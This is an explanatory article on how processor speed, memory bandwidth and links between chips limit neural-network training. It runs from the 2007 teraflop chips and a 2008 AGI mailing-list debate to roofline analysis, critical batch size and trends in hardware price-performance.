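# How faster processors affect AI research and AI capability

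## The chips announced in 2007 and what AI researchers hoped from them

Artificial intelligence (AI) software uses processors to do arithmetic and memory chips to hold the numbers. Manufacturers improve both kinds of chip every year. AI researchers use these chips to build their systems and test their ideas, so better chips ought to bring better AI sooner. But making processors a hundred times faster would probably not make AI advance a hundred times faster, because memory may fail to keep up with the processor, a laboratory with enough money can get the same speed by buying more of the old chips, and a better method can do the same job with less arithmetic.

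Within a few months in 2007, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA put roughly the speed of a 1996 supercomputer on a single chip or in a single box, and Intel and IBM described ways to bring memory much closer to the processor. By the following summer, people who hoped to build human-level AI were arguing over whether the faster chips or the closer memory mattered more.

### Operations, bytes and parameters

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Computation is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A gigaflop chip does 10^9 FLOP/s, a teraflop chip 10^12 and a petaflop machine 10^15. People in the field call computation "compute", whether it has already been used or is only available.

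Before a processor can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch them from memory. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can move per second between its memory and its arithmetic units. When bandwidth is too low, the arithmetic units sit idle and the chip's FLOP/s figure is a poor guide to its actual speed.

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture, and multiplies them by weights, which are the network's parameters. It adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple function, and sends the results to another layer, which does the same with other weights. In training, a computer runs the network on examples, measures how far its output is from the right one, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number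 of times. Inference means running the trained network, with its parameters fixed, to produce output. In the simplest kind of network, each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per input, so a network with 100 million parameters needs about 200 million FLOP to process one input. Training takes more computation per example because the computer must also trace the error back through every layer.

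### Products and laboratory demonstrations

In February 2007, Intel announced an experimental processor with 80 small cores (units that each run their own instructions) that reached a teraflop at 62 watts (Intel, 2007). Intel compared it with ASCI Red, which it had built for Sandia National Laboratories and which in 1996 became the first computer to reach that speed. ASCI Red needed nearly 10,000 Pentium Pro processors, more than 2,000 square feet of floor space and over 500 kilowatts. By these figures, the power needed for a teraflop had fallen by a factor of about 8,000.

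The comparison favours the new chip because ASCI Red was a complete computer with its own memory, whereas the 62 watts covers one processor with almost none. The 62-watt figure is also for peak speed, which the arithmetic units reach when data always arrives on time. Held gave a figure of 97 watts for a teraflop on an actual program, a simulation of spreading heat, in *Beyond Multi-core*, an Intel talk on the chip. That program suited the chip unusually well. *Teraflops Prototype Processor with 80 Cores*, by Hoskote, Vangal and colleagues, reported results for four test programs, all of which Intel's engineers had written by hand in assembly code and sized to fit the memory on the chip. The heat simulation ran at 73.3 per cent of peak. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices (tables of numbers), the test closest to what a neural network does, ran at 37.5 per cent, and a Fourier transform at 2.7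 per cent.

Each core had 2 kilobytes of memory for data. *Lessons Learned from the 80-core Tera-scale Research Processor* (Dighe and colleagues, 2009) gives the chip's total memory, including memory for instructions, as 400 kilobytes. At four bytes per number, the data memory of all 80 cores could hold about 40,000 numbers. A network with even a million parameters would have had to stream them in from outside the chip.

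Intel's engineers knew this, and memory was the other half of their programme. Shimpi (2007) explained in *The Era of Tera* that processors with one, two and four cores all had the same memory bandwidth at the time, so every added core left less for each. Widening the connection to memory helps only up to a point, because a controller with six memory channels would need about 1,800 pins, which makes the wiring impractical. Intel proposed stacking memory directly against the processor, so that thousands of short vertical connections could replace the pins. In September 2006 Intel (2006) had described a 20-megabyte memory chip bonded to the processor in this way, with more than a terabyte per second flowing between them. This was still an aim in Held's talk, where the stacked memory appears as a prototype in progress, with 256 kilobytes for each core. Intel had no plans to sell the 80-core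 chip, and Shimpi reported that the company estimated buyers would see the benefits of the research in five to ten years.

IBM was closer to a factory. In April 2007 IBM (2007), in *IBM Extends Moore's Law to the Third Dimension*, announced a manufacturing process for "through-silicon vias". Engineers etch holes through a thinned wafer of silicon and fill them with metal, so that signals pass straight up and down between stacked chips instead of along wires at their edges. IBM put the gain at a thousandfold shorter path for the data and up to a hundred times as many channels. It promised samples in the second half of 2007 and production in 2008, but the first use was to be in amplifiers for wireless devices. Memory stacked on a processor remained in development, with a converted Blue Gene supercomputer chip as the test case. (Chip stacking did later give AI its standard memory, high-bandwidth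 memory, which sits beside the processor.)

The graphics companies were closer to a usable machine. A graphics processor, or GPU, computes many pixels of an image at once, and the same parallel hardware can do other arithmetic. In March 2007, AMD showed a single Windows computer with two of its next-generation R600 GPUs passing a teraflop on a stream of multiplications and additions (AMD, 2007, *AMD Demonstrates Accelerated Computing Solution that Breaks Teraflop Barrier*). AMD claimed this was ten times the speed of the high-performance servers of the day. It was a press demonstration, but the hardware was on its way to market.

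NVIDIA (2006) unveiled CUDA in November 2006, a programming system with a compiler for the common language C that let programmers write general calculations for a graphics processor. When NVIDIA (2007) released a public test version in February 2007, it suggested oil exploration, bioscience and financial modelling as uses. In June, NVIDIA (2007) announced Tesla, a line of graphics processors for scientists, each with 128 parallel processors and up to 518 gigaflops. Each also had 1.5 gigabytes of memory and a peak bandwidth of 76.8 gigabytes per second, according to the product overview from NVIDIA (2007). eWeek's *Nvidia Tackles High-Performance Computing* (2007) reported that a single card would cost $1,499 and go on sale in August. Of the hardware in these announcements, the Tesla card was the one an AI researcher with a modest grant could buy that year and program.

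AI was a small part of the sales pitch for the chips. In *Recognition, Mining and Synthesis Moves Computers to the Era of Tera*, Dubey (2005) had already based Intel's case for teraflop computers partly on machine learning. Dubey wrote that computers would build mathematical models from the images and records people gave them, which ordinary machines were too slow to do at a useful speed. Intel's 2007 announcement listed artificial intelligence among the things that might become "everyday realities". In the note *NVIDIA announces Tesla*, Modha (2007), a researcher in brain-inspired computing, singled out the simulation of neurons from the uses NVIDIA advertised.

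### The argument of June 2008

In June 2008 Roadrunner, a supercomputer developed by IBM and Los Alamos National Laboratory, became the first to sustain a petaflop. It cost $100 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New supercomputer is fastest of the fleet* (2008), and was meant mainly for nuclear-weapons work. The news started a thread on the AGI mailing list, which was about artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can match people at most kinds of mental work.

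In October 2007 Matt Mahoney wrote that, in hindsight, earlier AI had lacked the necessary hardware, though at no point since the 1950s had anyone known it at the time. Ed Porter (2007) replied that working with small machines had led researchers to think in terms of small models. He wanted about 10^13 bytes of memory for human-level knowledge of the world, and forecast that within seven years a manufacturer could build such a machine, with ten million simple processors, at a marginal cost of about $40,000.

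*IBM, Los Alamos scientists claim fastest computer* (Porter, 2008) quotes at length a 2008 exchange that Derek Zahn opened. Zahn argued that the new chips had little memory relative to their speed. By an old rule of thumb, a computer should have one bit or one byte of memory for each operation per second, but Tesla had about 0.03 bits. Bandwidth to large memories was also growing much more slowly than arithmetic speed. AI methods would therefore gain from the new chips only if they performed many operations for each byte they moved, a property called high arithmetic intensity.

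The figures for the 2007 Tesla card support Zahn's point. The card could do nearly seven operations in the time it took to fetch one byte, or about 27 for each four-byte number, but the simple network with 100 million parameters needs only two operations per parameter. At peak speed, the card would do the arithmetic for one input in about 0.4 milliseconds but would need about 5 milliseconds to read the parameters. Its arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 90% of the time, unless the program applied each parameter to many inputs before fetching the next. Zahn concluded instead that researchers could make their model neurons far more elaborate with almost no loss of speed.

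Mahoney replied that the balance of processing, memory and bandwidth was "just about right for AGI", based on a comparison with the brain. A cubic millimetre of brain tissue holds about a billion synapses, the connections between neurons, and Mahoney estimated that an ordinary PC could simulate that many. About a million nerve fibres leave the cube, each carrying some 10 bits per second, and off-the-shelf network equipment could handle the total of 10 megabits per second. Mahoney did not expect the balance to shift, because processing power and memory grew at about the same rate under Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

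Porter thought the PC estimate was nearly a hundred times too high because of how programs access memory. Memory chips deliver a long run of neighbouring bytes quickly but take tens of nanoseconds to start at a new address. Connections in the brain are irregular, so Porter assumed that a simulation would have to jump to a new address for almost every synapse. A PC could do that perhaps 25 million times a second, and each synapse needs both a read and a write, which leaves 10 to 20 million updates a second for a billion synapses. Porter thought that even Ranger, a $60 million supercomputer in Texas with about 63,000 cores, might have bandwidth "one or two orders of magnitude too low" (ten to a hundred times) for many kinds of human-level thinking. Porter still expected Ranger to be good enough for very valuable research and for building systems that would outdo people in many ways.

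That evening Mahoney proposed avoiding the problem by storing the connections as a full matrix, with an entry for every possible pair of neurons whether or not they connect. For 100,000 neurons this takes 10^10 entries, or 1.25 gigabytes at one bit each. Most of the entries are zeros, but the computer can read the matrix from beginning to end without jumping around in memory. Porter objected that a synapse needs at least two bytes, which would increase the total to 20 gigabytes, and that learning keeps changing which neurons connect. Porter's own design for AGI also matched patterns in a graph, and a matrix of weights did not fit it well.

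Two weeks later, *What Sort of Hardware $33K and $850K Buys Today* (Porter, 2008) gave an estimate of about 10 million synapse activations a second for one memory channel using random access. If the channel instead read a matrix in sequence at the gigabyte per second that Mahoney claimed, it could handle 125 million with eight-byte entries or 500 million with two-byte ones, which is 12.5 to 50 times as many. That is about the size of the shortfall Porter had seen in Ranger, so much of the apparent disagreement over hardware was about which algorithm it would run. Porter doubted that the matrix method would keep its advantage when most entries were zero. With random access, an $850,000 cluster with enough memory to store a rat's synapses would run at about 1/200th of the speed of the rat's brain, and Porter hoped that chips with memory layers connected by through-silicon vias would close the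 gap.

These estimates were rough. Porter put the number of synapses that matter in a human brain between 10^12 and 10^15, a thousandfold range, and none of the three tied their figures to any actual program's performance. The neural networks that researchers soon began to train on graphics processors did rely on the kind of matrices Mahoney had in mind, which suited them to chips that work best when a program does many operations per byte of data.

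### From chip to capability

The exchange left open how much more capable a program becomes with ten times the hardware. A faster chip leads to a more capable model by increasing training compute, the total FLOP used to train it. That total is the peak speed of one chip, times the share of the peak it achieves, times the number of chips, times the seconds they run. A single teraflop chip at 37.5 per cent of its peak does about 10^18 FLOP in thirty days. A model's capability also depends on data and algorithms, and ten times the compute won't necessarily give ten times the ability, which may not even have a natural unit. Faster chips and memory also make inference quicker and cheaper, so a finished model can spend longer on a problem or serve more people. They also let researchers run more experiments, some of which yield better algorithms that make the next training run more effective on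 the same chips.

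## How arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth limit the training of a neural network

During training, a chip's arithmetic units often wait for data from its memory or for results from other chips. Most recent training runs have achieved between a fifth and a half of the chips' published speed.

### One training step

Most of today's language models are transformers, neural networks in which every layer contains several large matrices of weights. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a list of several thousand numbers. A training step begins with a batch of tokens, often several million. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies the batch by each layer's matrices in turn, and the last layer outputs a prediction of the next token at every position. The computer compares these predictions with the real text to calculate the loss, a measure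 of how wrong they are. In the backward pass, it works through the layers in reverse to find the gradient, which is a list of how much the loss would change for a slight change in each weight. In the weight update, it uses the gradient to adjust the weights.

In the forward pass, a layer multiplies a matrix X, which holds a batch of B tokens in B rows and D columns, by a weight matrix W with D rows and F columns. The product XW has B × F entries, each a sum of D products, so the forward pass takes 2BDF FLOP. The backward pass needs two more multiplications of the same size. One combines the error signal from the following layer with X to get the gradient for W, and the other combines that signal with W to get the error signal for the preceding layer. The total is 6BDF FLOP. Since W has D × F parameters, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 in the forward pass and 4 in the backward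 pass.

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* (Austin et al., 2025), a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives this derivation. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, credits the rule to papers by OpenAI and DeepMind, which also checked it by experiment. By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. One of NVIDIA's current Rubin chips would need almost ten years to do that at its full 16-bit speed.

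The rule counts only multiplication by weight matrices, but for large models the rest of the arithmetic is small. The weight update takes a few operations per parameter once per step, whereas the two passes take 6 per parameter for each of the step's millions of tokens. The main omission is attention, the part of a transformer that compares the tokens of a text with one another, because its arithmetic grows with the square of the text's length. If a text has T tokens and the model represents each as a list of D numbers, attention increases the total arithmetic by a fraction of about T/(8D). With D around 8,000, the increase is 6 per cent for a text of 4,000 tokens and reaches 100 per cent only at about 64,000 tokens.

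Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many alternative sub-networks. For these models, the rule counts only the parameters that a token uses. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, according to NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). The chips still have to hold all 685 billion in memory.

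### The roofline model

The arithmetic in an operation takes at least its FLOP divided by the chip's peak speed, and moving the data takes at least its bytes divided by the memory bandwidth. A chip can usually do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the time. This gives the roofline model:

attainable speed = min(peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity, the line rises and then runs flat, like a roof. It bends where the intensity equals the peak speed divided by the bandwidth. NVIDIA rates the Rubin chip at 4 petaflops for 16-bit numbers and 19.2 terabytes per second, so the limit changes from memory bandwidth to arithmetic speed at about 208 operations per byte. (At the chip's launch in January 2026, Tom's Hardware gave the bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second, which would put the bend at 182.) For the 2007 Tesla card, the bend was at about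 seven operations per byte.

The two operations below use matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, and each number takes up two bytes. The elementwise operation does one calculation on every entry of a single matrix and writes the result back to memory.

| | Matrix multiplication | Elementwise operation |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 1.1 × 10^12 | 6.7 × 10^7 |
| Bytes moved | 403 million | 268 million |
| Operations per byte | 2,731 | 0.25 |
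| Attainable speed | 4,000 teraflops | 4.8 teraflops |
| Shortest time | 275 microseconds | 14 microseconds |

Arithmetic limits the multiplication, and a chip with twice the bandwidth would do it no faster. Bandwidth limits the elementwise operation, which runs at about a thousandth of the chip's peak. It does 16,000 times less arithmetic than the multiplication, yet takes a twentieth of the time. (Elementwise work runs on separate, slower arithmetic units, but memory is still the limit.)

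Matrix multiplication can be efficient because its arithmetic grows with the cube of the matrix's side, while its data grows only with the square. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model* by Austin and colleagues, shows that when the batch is small compared with the weight matrix, the arithmetic intensity (operations per byte moved) in 16-bit arithmetic is roughly the number of tokens in the batch. To reach peak speed, a Rubin chip therefore needs to process a little over 200 tokens each time it reads the weights, and the H100, its predecessor from 2022, needs about 300. Processing one token at a time, as when a model writes text for a single user, would limit Rubin to half a per cent of its peak.

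Chips also do arithmetic more slowly in practice than their data sheets claim. Austin and colleagues put the usual maximum at 80 to 85 per cent of the claimed peak for NVIDIA's H100 and B200, and at about 95 per cent for Google's TPUs.

### The memory wall

William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1995 for the consequences of arithmetic improving faster than memory. Suppose a program finds 80 per cent of its data on the chip and fetches the other 20 per cent from main memory. If a fetch takes more than five times as long as an operation, the fetches limit the program's speed, and faster arithmetic won't help. Gholami, Yao and colleagues found in *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) that the gap had kept widening. Every two years over a twenty-year period, peak arithmetic speed tripled, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips grew 1.4-fold.

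When arithmetic speed grows faster than memory bandwidth, the bend in the roofline moves right, and a program that kept one generation of chips busy can leave the next partly idle. Between NVIDIA's GB200 and Rubin, the bend moved left for 16-bit arithmetic, from about 310 operations per byte to 208, but right for 4-bit arithmetic, where NVIDIA put most of the new speed. *LatentMoE* (2026) lists the GB200 at 10 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic and 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, or 1,250 operations per byte. Rubin's figure for 4-bit training is about 1,820.

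Engineers have several ways to get more operations out of each byte. The oldest is to put a small, fast memory on the processor. A program cuts the matrices into tiles, loads two tiles into this memory, and uses every number in them many times before fetching the next pair. For square tiles of 16-bit numbers, the intensity is half the tile's width, so Rubin would need tiles about 416 numbers wide to reach its bend if nothing else on the chip saved repeated loads. Some companies rely almost entirely on on-chip memory. According to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), Groq's chip has hundreds of megabytes of it at about 80 terabytes per second, and Cerebras's wafer-sized processor has tens of gigabytes at petabytes per second. In both, this memory is fast but small, so a large model needs many of these processors.

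A second method is to fuse operations. If the elementwise operation in the table followed the multiplication, the chip could apply it to each tile before writing the tile to memory, which would save most of the 14 microseconds. FlashAttention fuses the steps of attention in this way. A straightforward program builds a table with a score for every pair of tokens, writes it to memory, and reads it back to turn the scores into weights that add up to one. For a text of 8,192 tokens, one such table takes 134 megabytes, and a layer may need dozens. FlashAttention goes through the text in chunks and keeps only a running maximum, a running sum and a running output, which it corrects as each new chunk arrives. It does essentially the same arithmetic without writing the full table to main memory.

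Memory capacity can also limit training. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and in an example from How To Scale Your Model, with 64 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens, storing them would take 84 terabytes. Programs therefore discard many of these results and compute them again when needed. Gholami and colleagues estimate that this can cut memory use by up to a factor of five while adding 20 per cent more arithmetic. The extra arithmetic takes less time on faster processors.

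Larger batches help because the chip uses each weight for more tokens once it has fetched it. Numbers with fewer bits also help, because they take up fewer bytes and the chip can multiply them faster. But the speed can increase by a larger factor than the bytes decrease. Going from 16 to 8 bits on Rubin halves the bytes and multiplies the peak speed by 4.4, so the batch needed to keep the chip busy rises from about 208 tokens to about 456.

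Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the GB200 chip's peak arithmetic speed. When NVIDIA's engineers trained DeepSeek-V3 on 256 of these chips, the switch made training only 22 per cent faster, from 857 to 1,048 teraflops per chip. Matrix multiplication took under half of the running time in DeepSeek-V3, compared with about 70 per cent in Llama 3 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. If matrix multiplication takes half the time, doubling its speed makes the whole training step at most a third faster. On the GB200, the remaining bottleneck was often the CPU, which could not issue instructions to the GPU fast enough.

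### Splitting the work between chips

No single chip can hold a large model or train it in a reasonable time, so the links between chips limit training too, along with arithmetic and memory. A Rubin chip exchanges 3 terabytes per second with the other 71 chips in its rack over NVIDIA's NVLink connections, a sixth of its memory bandwidth. It exchanges 0.45 terabytes per second with the rest of the cluster, about a fortieth of its memory bandwidth. The roofline model applies here too, with bytes sent between chips in place of bytes read from memory.

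Engineers combine several ways of dividing the work of training. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how much data has to be moved for each one.

In data parallelism, every group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. After the backward pass, the groups add up their gradients, and each copy receives about two numbers per parameter. This traffic doesn't grow with the number of tokens, so it takes up a smaller share of the step when each copy processes more of them. If Rubin chips exchange 16-bit gradients over the outside network, each copy needs about 12,000 tokens per step for the arithmetic to take longer than the exchange. A batch of 4 million tokens is then enough for only about 340 copies.

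Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across chips. Each chip multiplies its own piece, and the chips then combine their partial results in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. With four times as many chips, each does a quarter of the arithmetic, but even in the best arrangement the amount of data it exchanges falls only by half. NVIDIA advises keeping tensor parallelism within the group of chips that NVLink connects.

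Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to each group of chips, called a stage. Stages send each other little data, only the results at their boundaries, but each stage must wait for the previous one to finish. Engineers therefore split the batch into microbatches that go through the pipeline one after another. With p stages and m microbatches, the idle share of the time is (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) in the simplest schedule. Eight stages are idle 47 per cent of the time with 8 microbatches and 11 per cent with 56. However, smaller microbatches mean that chips process fewer tokens each time they read the weights, so memory bandwidth again limits training speed. Newer schedules fill the idle time by postponing the calculation of weight gradients, which no other stage needs.

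Mixture-of-experts models add expert parallelism, which places different experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs. Without optimisation, this exchange can take up to 60 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's training time. When NVIDIA's engineers spread the experts over 64 chips, tokens had to travel between eight H100 machines of eight chips each, but they stayed inside a single 72-chip GB200 rack. In 8-bit arithmetic, training ran at 368 teraflops per chip on 1,024 H100s and 1,048 teraflops per chip on 256 GB200s. Part of that gain came from the links between chips and the larger memory rather than from faster arithmetic.

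### Utilisation in recent runs

The usual measure of all these losses together is model FLOP utilisation. It is the number of tokens processed per second, times the FLOP the model requires per token, divided by the chips' peak speed. The measure excludes recomputation, because repeated work does not advance the training. It is also stricter than the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software displays, which can stay high while a chip waits for memory, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out.

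*Neurograf v1* (2026) shows that utilisation depended heavily on model size in a family of Romanian language models trained on four H100s. It was 12 per cent for the model with 160 million parameters, whose matrices were too small to keep the chips busy, and about 51 per cent for the models with 1.5 and 3.2 billion. It fell to 42 per cent for the model with 6 billion.

Larger clusters tend to reach a smaller share of their peak arithmetic speed. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21 per cent and a best of 31 per cent on up to 512 GPUs, falling to 14 per cent in a phase with long texts and below 10 per cent in the training that followed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 per cent on NVIDIA's B300 chips during steady running, and 18 per cent including the slow periods after restarts. NVIDIA's own tuned 16-bit benchmarks reach about a third of peak on 256 chips, for both the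 H100 and the GB200. These runs differ in model and software as well as size, so they do not isolate the effect of adding chips.

Utilisation also depends on which peak speed the formula uses. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the speed of 4-bit training by the 16-bit peak, which makes the result easy to compare with older runs but allows "utilisation" above 100 per cent.

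### Critical batch size

Data parallelism can use more chips if the batch grows with them, but this speeds up training only while a larger batch reduces the number of steps. The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the gradient over all possible data. When the batch is small, the estimate is mostly noise, so doubling the batch makes each step almost twice as useful. The estimate becomes more accurate as the batch grows, until doubling the batch doubles the computation per step but barely improves the step.

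McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. The best improvement in loss from one step with batch size B is

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise / B)

where ΔL_max is the improvement from a perfectly accurate gradient. In its simplest form, the noise scale B_noise is the variance of the gradient between examples, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Over a whole run, the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given loss obey

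(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the fewest steps a run can take at any batch size, and E_min is the fewest examples it can use. The critical batch size is E_min / S_min, which in theory roughly equals the noise scale. A run at that size takes 2 × S_min steps and uses 2 × E_min examples.

Suppose a laboratory is training at the critical batch size and switches to ten times as many chips of the same kind to make the batch ten times larger. The number of steps falls from 2 to 1.1 times the minimum, so training runs 1.8 times as fast, but the total computation rises 5.5-fold. If the laboratory instead kept the same number of chips but made each ten times faster, it could train ten times as fast with the old batch size and no extra computation, as long as memory and the links between chips had improved as much. More chips are therefore a poor substitute for faster ones above the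 critical batch size, though they are nearly as good below it. The laboratory could also keep the same batch size and divide each step among more chips, but communication between the chips would then limit the speedup.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight kinds of task, training most of the models at many batch sizes. They derived it from assumptions they call unfounded, but the noise scale still predicted the critical batch size to within roughly a factor of ten. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images, for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to over 10 million observations, for the team version of the video game Dota. The Dota figure is a lower bound because a full comparison would have cost too much. The critical batch size typically grew at least tenfold during a training run. At a given loss it did not depend on model size, though larger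 models reach lower losses and can then use larger batches.

More recent measurements on language models agree that the critical batch size grows, but differ on the pattern. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it directly on the OLMo models and found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. By starting with a small batch and enlarging it as the critical batch size grew, they trained a billion-parameter model to a slightly better loss in 43 per cent fewer steps.

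Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that the critical batch size depends mainly on the number of training tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their formula as 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the number of tokens in the whole run. The critical batch size is therefore about 4 million tokens for a run of 150 billion and, if the formula holds that far, 10 million for a run of a trillion. Ten times as much data allows a batch only about three times as large, so the number of sequential steps still more than triples.

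### How large a run can get

Those consecutive steps limit the size of a run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled three-month training runs with 20 tokens of data per parameter, and searched for the best way to divide each run among chips. With H100s in groups of eight, utilisation began to fall substantially at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute of the largest run of 2024. Beyond that size, adding chips still helps, but each additional chip contributes less.

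Faster arithmetic and memory stop helping at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP for a three-month training run, because each operation has a minimum delay. Even a tiny matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds on a GPU, and sending the result to another chip takes a few more, so the estimate allows 9 microseconds for each multiplication and transfer. It counts 400 consecutive multiplications per training step in a 100-layer network, so each step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, and about 2.2 billion steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per step, the network can process about 9 × 10^15 tokens, enough to train 4.4 × 10^14 parameters. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the total is 2.3 × 10^31 FLOP. This ceiling rises with the square of the batch size and falls with the square of both the delay and the number of layers, so it could easily be off by a factor of ten or more.

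Better hardware raises the amount of training compute at which utilisation falls, but no single improvement raises it much. Cutting every delay to a tenth raises it to 10^29 FLOP, and linking all chips at NVLink speed raises it to 4 × 10^29. Doing both raises it to 5 × 10^31. Current racks connect 72 chips instead of eight, so the bandwidth limit is probably higher than in the 2024 model, though that model also left out chip failures, which would lower the limit.

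Batch size matters more than any of these. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows as training compute to the power 1/6. With the exponent of 0.33 that DeepSeek's researchers reported, utilisation would stay high up to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The formula from Zhang and colleagues implies an exponent between the two, about 0.24, when data and parameters grow together, but it was fitted to far smaller runs. Cost may limit training sooner. At the rental prices of September 2024, a run of 10^30 FLOP on H100s would have cost over a trillion dollars.

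## How fast chips have improved since 2007

NVIDIA's Rubin chip can do about 7,700 times as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers as the company's 2007 Tesla card could with 32-bit numbers. In 4-bit training, Rubin does about 67,000 times as many, but that figure overstates the progress because 4-bit numbers are much less precise than 32-bit ones. Rubin also reads from memory 250 times as fast as the Tesla card.

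### Speed, memory and energy per chip

The main historical measurements are in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). Epoch, a research institute that collects data on AI, took peak figures from the data sheets of 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023. It fitted an exponential trend to each quantity and repeated the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the chips to estimate the uncertainty.

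| | Time to double | 90% range | Growth per year | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (32-bit) | 2.3 years | 2.1 to 2.6 | 35% | 45 |
| Memory capacity | 4 years | 3 to 6 | 19% | 47 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 years | 3 to 5 | 19% | 47 |
| Operations per second per watt (32-bit) | 3.0 years | 2.7 to 3.3 | 26% | 43 |
| Speed per dollar (32-bit) | 2.1 years | 1.6 to 2.9 | 39% | 33 |

Speed also doubled every 2.3 years in a second dataset of 1,948 general graphics processors from 2006 to 2021, so the trend goes back to the Tesla card. Memory improved a little faster on those processors than on the AI chips, with capacity doubling every 3.0 years and bandwidth every 3.6.

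Later estimates of speed depend on the number format. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit speed grew 36 per cent a year, almost the same as the 32-bit rate. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (updated November 2026) puts growth since 2015 at about 60 per cent a year, or a doubling every year and a half. This figure is for "raw machine learning performance" and presumably includes gains from the switch to shorter number formats.

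Epoch AI's figures for energy efficiency are slightly inconsistent. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, which fits the 40 per cent in its title. The 2026 overview repeats the 40 per cent but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean 29 per cent. In the overview's own example, NVIDIA's B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, or 32 per cent more each year, which is closer to the lower rate.

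### Price-performance

A laboratory with a fixed budget cares most about price-performance, the computing speed it can buy per dollar after inflation. Epoch AI estimated this in 2026 for the chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter, it calculated

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

over 24 kinds of chip. Each kind therefore counts in proportion to the money buyers spent on it, whereas the 2023 study gave a rarely bought chip the same weight as a bestseller. Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. If a chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, its score stays the same.

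By this measure, a dollar (at 2025 prices) bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 in late 2025. An exponential fitted to the twelve quarters rises by 49 per cent a year (90 per cent interval: 36 to 66 per cent), which means it doubles every 1.7 years.

Nearly all of the growth came in the second half of the period. Until mid-2024, price-performance rose by only 6 per cent a year, because most spending went to NVIDIA's H100 and H200, whose prices fell slowly. Sales of the next generation, Blackwell, began in late 2024. Two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, offered 1.8 and 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, and by the end of 2025 they accounted for 79 per cent of spending. Price-performance roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell.

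Three years of data with only one change of chip generation are a weak basis for a forecast. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 per cent a year instead of 49. The interval reflects how much the twelve quarters scatter around the trend. It doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the next generation will arrive on time or what NVIDIA will charge for it.

However, a longer comparison gives a similar rate. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as NVIDIA's P100 did at its launch in 2016, and it has about 200 times the performance. That is about 36 times the performance per dollar (Epoch gives 37, presumably from unrounded numbers). A 37-fold improvement over nine years is also 49 per cent a year. The 2023 study's range for speed per dollar corresponds to growth of 27 to 54 per cent a year, which overlaps with the new interval, so there is no clear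 evidence that progress has accelerated.

Multiplying by the number of bits does not fully remove the effect of shorter numbers. Rubin, for example, is 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so switching to 8-bit would more than double its score. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from manufacturers giving more of the chip to short formats.

### Where the gains came from

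The table compares Intel's experimental 80-core chip with two NVIDIA chips. The B200's speed and the NVIDIA chips' bandwidths come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and the other NVIDIA figures come from Epoch. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.

| | Intel 80-core, 2007 | H100, 2022 | H100, 2022 | B200, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 32-bit | 32-bit | 16-bit | 4-bit |
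| Peak speed (teraflops) | 1 | 66 | 990 | 9,000 |
| Power (watts) | 62 | 700 | 700 | about 1,000 |
| Picojoules per operation | 62 | 11 | 0.7 | 0.11 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | over 1 (planned) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 8 |

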